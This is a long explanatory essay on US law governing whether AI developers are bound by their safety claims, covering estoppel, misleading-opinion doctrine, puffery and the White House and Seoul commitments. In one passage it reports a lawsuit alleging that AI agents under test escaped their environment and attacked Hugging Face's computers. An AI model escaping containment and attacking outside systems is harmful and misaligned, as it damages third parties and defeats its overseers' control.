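# Whether AI developers can be legally bound by their own safety claims

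## What it means for a company to be bound by what it has said

Companies that build advanced AI systems warn legislators that the technology could cause a catastrophe, tell customers that the product on sale is safe to use, and publish promises about how they will test and contain their models. Judges, regulators and private parties in the United States draw on several older doctrines, from estoppel to consumer protection, to argue or decide whether such statements bind the company, because no single body of law settles the question. Each doctrine covers only some statements, made to some people.

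OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a good example of how widely a company's statements about AI risk can differ. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a 2023 declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In its litigation with Elon Musk, one of its founders, OpenAI asked the court to exclude the testimony of another signatory, the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Its lawyers called his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was assuring customers and the public that it had appropriate safeguards. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that those assurances were misleading.

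No general rule of law forbids this, though people may reasonably call it hypocrisy. Companies change their minds, and statements that sound opposed are often compatible. A company can think a risk deserves attention and still think a particular expert's account of it is guesswork. Federal procedure allows inconsistency even within a single lawsuit. Under Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*, a party may state as many claims or defenses as it has, "regardless of consistency". For example, a defendant can plead both that it never made a promise and that it kept any promise it did make.

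### Four legal effects

A company's past statement can matter in court in four ways. A court may bar the company from changing its position, enforce the statement as a promise, or hold the company liable because the statement was false or misleading. An opponent may also use the statement as evidence in a dispute about something else.

A developer might announce that outside experts test every one of its models before release and always will, then release a model that nobody outside has tested. If it had won an earlier lawsuit by telling the judge about this practice, it could be barred from telling the next judge that the practice never existed. This rule, judicial estoppel, stops a party from contradicting a position on which it earlier prevailed in court. A hospital that installed the developer's software because of the announcement might invoke promissory estoppel, which enforces a clear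 promise made without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and injustice would otherwise follow. A consumer regulator could sue for deception, meaning a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A person whom the model injured could show the announcement to a jury as evidence that the developer knew outside testing was a sensible precaution.

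The table gives the usual position under each heading. The bar on changing position has two entries because equitable estoppel and judicial estoppel work differently. Equitable estoppel stops a party from denying its earlier statement to someone who relied on it and would be harmed by the denial.

| Legal effect | What kind of statement counts | Who must have heard or relied on it | Who can sue or invoke it | Remedy |
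|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on changing position: judicial estoppel | A position taken before a court, on which the party prevailed | The earlier court must have accepted it | Nobody sues on it; an opponent raises it in a later case | The court disregards the new position |
| Bar on changing position: equitable estoppel | An earlier statement, usually of fact | The person now facing the denial must have relied on it | That person, usually in answer to the company's argument | The company may not deny what it said |
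| Enforceable promise: promissory estoppel | A clear promise | The person suing must have reasonably relied on it | That person | Enforcement of the promise, or money for the loss |
| Liability for a false or misleading statement | A claim or omission about something that matters to buyers or investors | For regulators, often nobody in particular; private plaintiffs usually need a link to their own loss | Regulators, state attorneys general and, under some statutes, customers, competitors or shareholders | Injunction, civil penalties, refunds or damages |
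| Use as evidence | Almost any relevant statement by the company | Nobody | Nobody can sue on the statement alone; a party with another claim or defense uses it | None of its own |

Most of the differences come from reliance, which means acting, or not acting, because of what someone said. Developers make their safety pledges to the public, and few people could name anything they did because of one. In federal court, a plaintiff must also have standing, which requires a connection to the matter in dispute and harm from it, according to the U.S. Courts' guide to civil procedure. That is a problem for someone who fears a catastrophe that has not happened. Public officials can often sue without proving that anyone in particular believed the company, so much of the practical force of safety claims depends on whether officials choose to act.

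Use as evidence may reach the furthest of the four, even though it gives nobody a right to sue. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), rejects the common assumption that voluntary commitments lack enforcement. It argues that developers who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards strengthen the case that those standards represent reasonable care. A company that falls short of reasonable care is open to a negligence claim. The paper's argument is a prediction about how judges would reason, and a jury could still find that a company had promised more than reasonable care requires.

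Bonta's suit combines two of the effects. It concerns a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and had also repeatedly assured users and the public of its safeguards. The warnings help Bonta argue that the company could foresee the attack, and the assurances are the statements he calls misleading. He therefore does not need to prove that the warnings and assurances contradict each other, though he would have less evidence if OpenAI had made only one kind of statement.

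### Where developers make safety statements

Where a company makes a statement affects how it words the statement and which legal doctrine can apply to it. Voluntary commitments to governments are the most ceremonial and tend to be broad. Safety frameworks are more exact. They are published documents in which developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. These frameworks usually center on what a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer calls if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not.

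Small differences in wording can affect how far a company is bound. In mid-2024, OpenAI's framework allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after safeguards, and to develop further only those that scored "high" or below. An outsider could find that the company had broken this rule. Google DeepMind left itself a choice by writing that it would pause "or implement additional protocols" if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready.

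The conditions in these documents are no longer remote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced during 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. Developers can also rewrite the thresholds. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, notes that companies revise their commitments unilaterally, and that when one weakens its standards, its rivals have a market incentive to follow. Anyone who wants to hold a company to a framework must therefore establish which version was in force at the relevant time. Since January 2026, a California statute, SB 53, has given some of these documents legal weight of their own.

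Developers publish a model safety report, or system card, alongside a major new model. It records which tests they ran and what they found, so most of its statements concern past events and are either true or false. Advertising and product pages serve a different purpose and use vaguer language. Testimony to a legislature can be grave in tone, but it is often about the technology in general more than the witness's own product. A witness who knowingly lies under oath commits a crime, whether or not anybody relied on the lie. In court filings, lawyers argue for a result, and judges expect them to.

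Companies that sell shares must disclose what could go wrong, so their securities filings emphasize risk. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026, it used 93 of 335 pages for risk factors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the company's warning to investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An advertisement for the same models would be unlikely to include that warning. Some of the difference between a company's statements comes from the law itself, since a company can be penalized for reassuring customers too much in its advertising or for failing to disclose dangers to investors.

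### The White House and Seoul commitments

Two sets of voluntary commitments recur in arguments about what developers have promised. On July 21, 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight of them, which it set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies undertook to:

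1. have internal and external teams attack their models in search of dangerous behavior, a practice known as red-teaming;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on capabilities, limitations and safety tests for significant new releases;
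7. give priority to research on societal risks;
8. build AI that helps with major social problems.

The document opens with the statement that companies "have a duty to make sure their products are safe" before release. That is the administration's language, and the numbered commitments are narrower. The companies promised to test their models, but not to withhold a model that tested badly. Ee and O'Brien pointed out soon afterwards, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the text did not specify how red-teaming results would affect release decisions.

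The first version was also narrow in scope. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. A developer behind the frontier could therefore release its best model yet without those commitments applying to it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, published when eight more companies signed in September 2023, closed this gap by comparing each new model with the company's own most advanced one. It also added qualifications, for instance that red-teaming should cover the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Apple joined in July 2024.

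The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The text includes no test for when that has happened and does not specify whether a state law would be enough. President Biden's executive order on AI did not survive the change of administration, but nobody undid the companies' commitments (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

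To check whether the companies had kept their word, the same researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what each had made public by the end of 2024. OpenAI came first with 83%, Apple last with 13%, and the average was 53%. On the protection of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons for keeping its security arrangements quiet. The scores therefore show that outsiders mostly could not tell whether companies had complied, not that companies had breached their commitments. The administration had created no mechanism to monitor the commitments and itself described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

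The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, go further on paper. The first sixteen signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds in them at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The strongest sentence in either document, in the fourth paragraph of AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is their promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring a risk back under its threshold.

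The companies decide most of what their pledge not to develop or deploy requires, although it reads like an enforceable promise. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. They have no end date, but the preamble allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve if the companies explain the change in public. Because the pledge is in paragraph IV, a company could argue that it may revise even that if it publishes its reasons.

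In its share filing, Anthropic, a Seoul signatory, warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The passage Ortutay quotes lists safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to the company's reputation as consequences. A company that kept the Seoul pledge to the letter would instead stop in that situation. The filing and the pledge do not strictly conflict, because the filing warns only that the company may fall short, not that it will. An investor and a regulator could still read the two statements quite differently.

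### How a lawsuit produces an answer

Most suits over AI safety claims are recent, and readers need to know some court procedure to judge what each one proves. A civil case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint and serves a copy on the defendant (U.S. Courts, *Civil Cases*). The complaint gives only the plaintiff's account. Bonta makes his allegations against OpenAI on "information and belief", a standard phrase for things a plaintiff believes but does not claim to know first-hand. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court had ruled on either account when the suit began.

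The defendant usually begins with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early because the alleged facts, even if true, would not amount to a violation of the law. The judge assumes those facts are true when ruling on the motion, so a plaintiff who survives it has shown that the legal theory is sound enough to proceed but has proved nothing about what the company did. The case can then normally move to discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Discovery matters in a dispute over safety claims because the company usually has the internal test results and warnings that would show whether a statement was true.

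After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the important facts are not in real dispute. Otherwise the case goes to trial before a judge or a jury, and the loser may appeal. The court can award money or issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Bonta wants an injunction that would change how OpenAI works, and he wants the company to give up profits from the practices he challenges.

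The parties to a civil suit can settle at any time, and very few suits go all the way to trial, according to the National Women's Law Center's *Fact Sheet* on civil litigation. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would cost more than the payment and expose its internal messages, and it commonly admits nothing. No judge has ruled on what the law requires in such a case, so the next plaintiff has no precedent to cite. But a settlement can bind the company more tightly than any public pledge it made, because if the parties have a judge enter the terms as a court order, breaking them can be contempt of court.

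The weight of a ruling also depends on which court issues it. The United States has a federal court system and a separate one in each state. Federal courts hear cases under federal statutes, as well as many disputes between citizens of different states, in which they apply state law. Bonta filed in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court, and relies on state law, including the Unfair Competition Law, California's statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Supreme Court has final authority over what that statute means. A federal judge who interprets it on a point the state's courts have not decided is predicting how they would rule. A trial judge's ruling, state or federal, does not bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive.

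## Telling promises and factual claims from opinion and sales talk

A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss often has to decide first what kind of statement the company made. A company might write "We encrypt our model weights" and "our security is world-class" in the same paragraph of a product page. A customer could sue over the first statement if it was false, but would probably lose a suit over the second.

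A statement of present fact, such as "we encrypt our model weights", is true or false on the day the company makes it, and a person with access could check it. A statement of intention, such as "we plan to move the weights to a more secure data center", reports a plan. The company lied if it had no such plan, but it told the truth if it had one and later dropped it. A statement is a promise if a reasonable listener would think the company had given up its freedom to change its mind. "We will not release the next model until we have moved the weights" meets that test, while statements that begin "we aim to" or "our current approach is to" usually do not.

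A forecast differs from a promise because it concerns events that the speaker does not control. A company can promise to guard its weights, but it can only predict that nobody will steal them. An opinion is a belief or judgment that the speaker presents as less than certain, such as "we believe our security is adequate". Many forecasts are also opinions. Puffery is praise too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable person to rely on. Judges distinguish it from fact by asking whether anyone could verify the claim, and nobody could verify "world-class" because there is no agreed scale. Puffery is harder to distinguish from opinion, and the difference depends on whether listeners would assume that the speaker had a real basis for the view.

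### Omnicare and the misleading opinion

The main authority on opinions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing-home residents, told investors when it sold shares to the public that it believed its contracts complied with federal and state law. The federal government later sued the company over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable for false or misleading statements in its registration statement, the document it must file before selling shares, even if it did not intend to mislead anyone.

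The Court rejected the funds' argument that a company that says "we believe we are following the law" conveys that it is in fact following it. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who claims that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a rival's televisions already have a higher resolution, her claim is false, even if she made it innocently. If she had begun with "I believe", her statement would still be true, because she did believe it and was admitting that she might be wrong.

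A company is therefore not liable merely because its honest opinion was mistaken. It can be liable if it did not hold the opinion, although Kagan made an exception for a speaker who turns out to be right by accident. It can also be liable if the sentence includes a false factual claim, as when the chief executive credits a patented technology that her company does not use. An opinion can also mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion.

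For AI developers, the rule on omissions probably matters most. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that investors who read "We believe our conduct is lawful" expect the company to have made some meaningful legal inquiry. The statement could mislead them if the company had consulted no lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. By the same reasoning, a developer that tells investors "we believe this model is safe to release" could mislead them if it had not tested the model for dangerous capabilities, or if its own safety team had concluded it was unsafe.

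Kagan also limited when an omission makes an opinion misleading. Reasonable investors know that opinions often rest on conflicting evidence, so a company need not disclose that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved. A developer could presumably stay silent about the doubts of one junior member of its safety team, but staying silent about doubts held by the head of the team would be riskier. Plaintiffs must identify particular facts that the company omitted, which Kagan called "no small task for an investor". Companies can protect themselves by disclosing the basis for an opinion or making clear how tentative it is.

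Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed with this part of the ruling. He accepted that an expert's opinion implies an investigation, but he thought listeners leave the expert to decide how much investigation is enough. He warned that the majority's test would let plaintiffs attack any honest opinion that proved wrong by calling the investigation inadequate. His objection is partly persuasive for AI safety, because experts disagree about what counts as adequate testing. But a developer that has published a safety framework has described the tests it considers necessary, so a court can compare the developer's investigation with those tests.

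*Omnicare* interpreted only section 11 of the Securities Act, and courts have extended it unevenly. In *City of Dearborn Heights v. Align Technology* (2017), the Ninth Circuit applied *Omnicare*'s standards to section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud. The Second Circuit had already done the same, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Ninth Circuit Extends the Supreme Court's Holding in Omnicare* (2017). Section 10(b) claims are harder to prove than section 11 claims because investors must also show that the speaker meant to deceive or was deliberately reckless.

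Lawyers have also drawn on Omnicare outside securities law, in disputes under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for government money. Akin Gump's *When Can Opinions be False and Result in False Claims Act Liability* links Omnicare to AseraCare, an Eleventh Circuit case about clinical judgments. Under that approach, two doctors can reasonably disagree without either opinion being false, but the federal appeals courts have given conflicting guidance.

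A consumer who sued over an AI safety claim would be asking a court to extend Kagan's reasoning further. In support, the consumer could cite her statement that her principles "are not unique to § 11" and also run through the common law of misrepresentation. She added that an opinion is especially likely to imply supporting facts when the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks, as a developer usually does. But she also stressed that registration statements are formal documents in which investors do not expect offhand judgments. People read advertisements and social media posts less trustingly, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally does not treat honestly stated opinions as deceptive.

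### The GitLab ruling on "we believe"

In *Dolly v. GitLab Inc* (2025), investors alleged that GitLab, which sells a software development platform, had overhyped its AI features. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint that August but allowed the investors to amend it. She classed "We feel good about our ability to compete" as puffery, along with several sentences that began "we believe". Phrases such as "I think" and "we feel", she wrote, "expressly indicate corporate optimism or puffery".

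GitLab had also told investors that 14 AI features were already available to customers. Anyone could check that claim, and the judge described it as one of several specific facts. The investors still lost on it because they did not name any feature that was unavailable when GitLab made the claim. A former employee's remark that the AI products were "not there yet" was too general to help them.

*2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026), written by three lawyers at the firm Cooley, concluded that qualifiers like "we believe" are "an effective defensive tool". The GitLab ruling supports that conclusion only partly. The judge also rejected claims based on unqualified statements, because the statements were too general, and she noted, citing Omnicare, that the investors had identified no omitted facts that would make GitLab's opinions misleading. In Omnicare, Kagan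 had refused to give companies immunity for using what she called "magic words". An investor who held an internal memo contradicting GitLab's stated belief would have had a much better case. No appeals court is likely to review the decision, because the investor in the class action later agreed to drop the claims (Bloomberg Law, *GitLab Shareholder Drops Suit Against Executives Over AI Demand*, 2026).

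Pao and colleagues also describe a March 2025 ruling about Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit. The judge dismissed claims about the phrase "fully driverless" but did not accept lack of falsity as a reason to dismiss those about "Level 4 autonomy", although the two phrases mean much the same. Pao and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge's difficulty in evaluating a technical term so early in the case. The published criteria for Level 4 may also matter, because a vehicle either meets them or does not. Safety frameworks contain many terms defined in a similar way. If a developer reports that a model is below its "high" threshold for cyberattack skills, a court can compare that claim with the developer's own definition. Pao and colleagues expect companies to respond by describing their technology less precisely.

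### Eight statements by AI developers

The table applies these tests to eight statements. The two advertising lines come from marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that the FTC cited in a proposed policy statement in July 2026. The others come from the commitments, frameworks and filings already described. The classifications are based on analogies to case law, and a judge could disagree with some of them.

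| Statement | Kind | Why | Wording that would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Like an expert in your pocket" | Puffery | Nobody can measure it | "Diagnoses as accurately as a specialist" would be a factual claim |
| "truth-seeking AI companion" | Probably puffery | Vague, though it hints at how the company trained the system | "We do not train it to favor any political view" would be a factual claim |
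| Companies "intend" the White House commitments to last until regulation replaces them | Intention | The verb reports a plan | "We will keep them until then" would be a promise |
| Seoul signatories undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring a risk under its threshold | Promise | It commits the companies to a course of conduct | "We would aim not to" would be an intention |
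| Google DeepMind will pause "or implement additional protocols" | Weak promise | The company can choose the easier option and define it later | Without the alternative, a firm promise |
| OpenAI, in 2024, could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards | Fact about its rules, arguably also a promise | Outsiders could compare a release with its score | "We generally expect to" would be an intention |
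| Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Forecast | It concerns a possible future | "Our model has already caused" a named harm would be a factual claim |
| Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the declaration Altman signed | Opinion on policy | "Should" expresses a value judgment | "Our tests show that our models raise this risk" would be a factual claim |

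Advertising slogans are the most disputed. The FTC proposed treating the companies' marketing as an implied claim that their systems aim for the best possible output. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, objected that consumers do not take such slogans seriously. He argued that if the agency thinks they do, it should produce surveys or other evidence for each company and each claim.

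Some common phrases are harder to classify than they look. "Safety is core to our mission" is normally puffery, but "a fifth of our researchers work on safety" is a factual claim. "We test before release" is also a factual claim, but it doesn't specify which models the company tests, or for what, so a plaintiff could not show that it was false merely by pointing to a test the company had skipped. "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release" would give the plaintiff a much more specific claim to challenge. Read strictly, neither statement about testing promises that the testing will continue.

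A stated probability of disaster is both a forecast and an opinion. If an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, no later event will prove the figure wrong. It could still mislead if the executive privately believed something very different. Kagan observed that a specific opinion implies a more careful investigation than a vague one, so a listener might assume someone had calculated the 10 percent. But in a podcast interview, most people would take the figure as a personal guess. If the executive added "according to our internal risk model", the statement would include a factual claim that a plaintiff could check.

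### Hedges, disclaimers and the right to amend

Hedges protect companies most when they talk to investors about the future. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects forward-looking statements, which include financial projections and management's plans. If a company attaches meaningful warnings to such a statement, investors generally cannot recover damages for it, even if the speaker knew it was false. Without those warnings, investors must prove that the speaker knew it was false. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted GitLab's warning that its assumptions "could prove inaccurate or incorrect". When a passage mixed claims about the present and the future, the judge examined each part separately. The protection covered GitLab's announcement that a feature would become generally available in December, but not its claim about the 14 features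 it already had.

A warning does not excuse a false statement of present fact, and sometimes the warning itself is misleading. GitLab's investors argued that the company had described risks as hypothetical after they had already materialized. Their claim failed because they alleged no facts showing that any of the risks had materialized. A developer that warned that its safeguards "could fail" when it knew they already had would face a stronger claim. In consumer law, a company also has to put its disclaimer where people will see it. Sayyed, who rejects much of the FTC's proposal, agrees with the agency that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service is inadequate.

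A reserved right to amend mainly affects promises. If a developer may change its framework at any time, for any reason and without notice, it has arguably promised nothing, and contract lawyers would call its commitment an illusory promise. If it must first publish and explain the change, as the Seoul preamble envisages, it has arguably promised at least to do that. But the right to amend applies only to the future. A developer that announces "our framework requires outside testing" while secretly skipping the tests has misdescribed its present practice, and a later amendment does not make the description true. Plaintiffs who face an amendment clause may therefore do better to argue that the company misstated a fact than that it broke a promise.

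### Public defenses of a company's conduct

The First Amendment may protect even a false factual claim if it is part of a public debate. It gives commercial speech less protection than political speech, and none when the commercial speech is false or misleading. In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), the California Supreme Court had to decide whether a company's answer to its critics was commercial or political speech. News organizations and campaigners had accused Nike's suppliers of underpaying and abusing workers. Nike denied it in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and false advertising law, alleging that the denials were false.

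The court held, by four votes to three, that Nike's statements, as Kasky alleged them, were commercial speech. It looked at the speaker, the intended audience and the content. Nike sold goods, was trying to reach current and potential customers, and was making factual claims about its own operations to protect its sales. The court did not decide whether the claims were false. It also left Nike's views on globalization and similar policy questions fully protected, even where they appeared in the same letter as the factual claims.

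The dissenting judge Ming Chin thought the ruling put one side of a debate at an unfair disadvantage, because Nike's critics kept full protection for their own mistakes. The majority answered that a company can easily verify facts about its own business and will keep speaking because it wants to make a profit. According to the Cato Institute, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without a decision, so the ruling still guides California courts.

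If a California developer answers its critics by telling customers that outside experts test all its models, the statement fits the Kasky test closely. A claim that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon is also about the developer's own product, but the majority's reasoning fits it less well because the developer may be unable to verify the claim even with full access to the model.

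### Warnings to Congress and open letters

The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court decisions of 1961 and 1965, also protects warnings to legislators. Under it, people who petition the government are generally not liable for doing so. In Noerr, railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign to obtain laws that would hurt truckers, and the Court held that antitrust law did not forbid it. Lower courts have since applied the doctrine to many other kinds of legal claim. It does not protect sham petitioning, in which someone uses the process itself to harm a rival and does not care about the result.

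Suppose a developer's chief executive tells a Senate committee that AI will soon help terrorists build weapons, and a smaller rival alleges that the executive exaggerated to win rules that would burden competitors. The developer could rely on the Noerr-Pennington doctrine and argue that the warning was a forecast about technology in general. A paper published by the Federalist Society cites the Supreme Court's 1978 *Bellotti* decision to support the view that government should not police falsity when companies comment on pending legislation. Customers would also struggle to show harm, since few people buy a product because its maker called it dangerous. The case against liability is even stronger for an open letter like the 2023 declaration, which expresses a view on policy and offers nothing for sale.

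On the other side, the Kasky majority wrote that an advertisement aimed mainly at consumers does not escape regulation just because the company also hopes to influence lawmakers. Alarming claims about what a model can do may also advertise it, and a developer may post its testimony on the website where it sells the model. Deliberate lies are riskier than exaggeration. In the federal government's case against the tobacco companies, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. held in 2009 that Noerr-Pennington does not protect deliberate misrepresentation.

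These arguments are strongest against factual claims a company makes about itself. "We test every model for this danger" can be false whether the company says it in a Senate hearing or on a product page, although Kasky would probably not cover the Senate statement unless the company was also addressing customers. A sincere warning that proves too gloomy is only a mistaken forecast, and it is hard to see how it could create liability by itself.

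A warning that is immune from suit can still be admitted as evidence. In the Pennington case, the Supreme Court noted that a trial judge may admit evidence of petitioning if it helps to show the purpose and character of other conduct. Bonta may therefore be able to use OpenAI's warnings as evidence in the Hugging Face case.

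## Judicial estoppel and positions that won in an earlier case

A company that has warned Congress about AI may have to explain the warning to a jury, but it can still argue that the warning was wrong. If a position won the company an earlier lawsuit, however, a judge can apply judicial estoppel to hold the company to that position, even if its new argument is correct. Judges developed the rule to stop parties from manipulating the courts, not to compensate people whom a company misled.

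### New Hampshire v. Maine

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), which concerned the two states' boundary along the Piscataqua River. King George II had fixed that boundary in 1740 at the "Middle of the River." In the 1970s, the states disputed lobster fishing rights off the river's mouth, and they had to settle what that phrase meant to draw a line at sea. They agreed that it meant the middle of the main navigation channel, and the Court accepted that reading and entered a judgment based on it in 1977. In 2000, New Hampshire sued over the river itself and argued that the boundary ran along the Maine shore, which would have given New Hampshire the whole river and a naval shipyard.

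Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the Court, dismissed the suit without deciding who was right about the history. She named three factors that judges usually weigh:

1. The later position must be "clearly inconsistent" with the earlier one.
2. The party should have persuaded the earlier court to accept its position. If it lost, there is no risk that two courts will contradict each other, and nobody will suspect that it misled one of them.
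3. The party would gain an unfair advantage, or impose an unfair burden on its opponent, if the judge let it switch.

Ginsburg added that these three factors were not rigid requirements and that other considerations could matter in particular cases. All three counted against New Hampshire. None of the readings it had offered in the 1970s put the middle of the river at the Maine shore.

New Hampshire replied that it had only compromised in 1977. The Court answered that the compromise had let the state settle on good terms, and that both states had told the Court the deal was in their interest (full opinion on FindLaw). This part of the ruling matters to companies because they settle most of their lawsuits. But the 1977 settlement counted because the Court had reviewed and endorsed the states' reading. If a developer pays a plaintiff to drop a case, no judge has accepted anything the developer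 argued.

New Hampshire also said it had not researched the history thoroughly enough the first time. Ginsburg agreed that a mistake might excuse a change of position, but she did not believe the state had made one, because it had studied the history closely in the 1970s and the documents it now relied on had been available then. A developer that changed its position because of new safety tests would have a better excuse than one that changed it after rereading its old results.

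### Equitable estoppel

Equitable estoppel is older than judicial estoppel and protects the person who relied on a statement. The other side must have made the statement to that same person, as Justice Clarence Thomas noted in a concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Keathley v. Buddy Ayers Construction, Inc.* (2026).

Suppose a developer tells a hospital that its chatbot blocks advice about dangerous drug doses, so the hospital switches off its own filter. If the two later fight over who should pay for an accident, a judge might not let the developer deny that it had offered to do the blocking, even if it never said so in court. But an injured patient who had not heard the statement could not invoke this rule. Judicial estoppel would not require the patient to have known about or relied on the developer's earlier statement, but a court would have to have accepted it.

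### Keathley and honest mistakes

Thomas Keathley and his wife filed for bankruptcy in Arkansas in December 2019, and the court approved a plan to repay all their debts over five years without interest. In August 2021, Keathley had a car accident in Mississippi with a driver who worked for Buddy Ayers Construction. He told his bankruptcy lawyer that he intended to sue the company, and he sued in December 2021. Neither Keathley nor the lawyer told the bankruptcy court about the claim, although debtors must list legal claims among their assets.

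In March 2023, the company asked the judge in the injury case to apply judicial estoppel. Courts that use the doctrine this way treat omitting a claim as an implied statement that it doesn't exist. Keathley corrected his list immediately. He swore that he had told his bankruptcy lawyer about the accident and believed that was all he needed to do.

Keathley lost anyway. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, excused an omission as a mistake only if the debtor did not know the facts behind the claim or had no possible motive to hide it. Keathley knew about the accident, and he had a possible motive because the bankruptcy court might have made him pay interest if his creditors had learned of the claim. The Fifth Circuit upheld the decision against him, although one of its judges saw evidence of an honest mistake.

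On June 11, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Fifth Circuit's test. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the test too rigid, because judicial estoppel is a matter of fairness, so judges must be free to consider all the evidence. She also called it too broad, because almost every debtor knows the facts of their own claim and could gain something by hiding it. Judges must instead look at "the totality of the circumstances" to decide whether the debtor really made a mistake. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Keathley had made one.

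They also assumed, without deciding, that judicial estoppel applies to bankruptcy omissions and that a mistake is a valid excuse. They did not decide whether a party must have acted in bad faith, although both sides had argued the point at length. The answer would matter to a large AI company, which might have law firms in several states that contradict each other because nobody compared their briefs. If the doctrine requires bad faith, an opponent would have to show more than poor coordination.

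A judge who follows Jackson's approach would probably ask who approved the developer's earlier statement, what they knew at the time and how quickly the company corrected it. Accident is a plausible explanation for an item left off a form, but much less so for an argument that a team of lawyers wrote, filed and defended at a hearing.

### The doubts of Thomas and Sotomayor

Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed with all of Jackson's opinion but questioned whether federal courts have the power to use judicial estoppel. He traced the doctrine to an 1857 Tennessee decision and noted that most courts elsewhere still did not follow it a century later. As late as 1980, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to adopt it. Every federal appeals court now recognizes the doctrine in some form, but Thomas found no basis for it in any statute, procedural rule or traditional power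 of the federal courts. In his view, a judge who relies on general powers of fairness needs a precedent from the founding era, and judicial estoppel appears to have none.

Thomas also read New Hampshire v. Maine narrowly. It was apparently the only case in which the Supreme Court had enforced judicial estoppel, and it involved the same two parties in the same court. He thought equitable estoppel might have justified the same result. Keathley's case was very different, because Buddy Ayers Construction had played no part in the bankruptcy and stood to escape liability for reasons that had nothing to do with the accident.

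If a majority adopted Thomas's view, judicial estoppel would be much less useful against AI developers. Someone harmed by a chatbot will rarely have opposed the developer in an earlier lawsuit, and might have to prove reliance on what the developer told the earlier court, which almost nobody could do.

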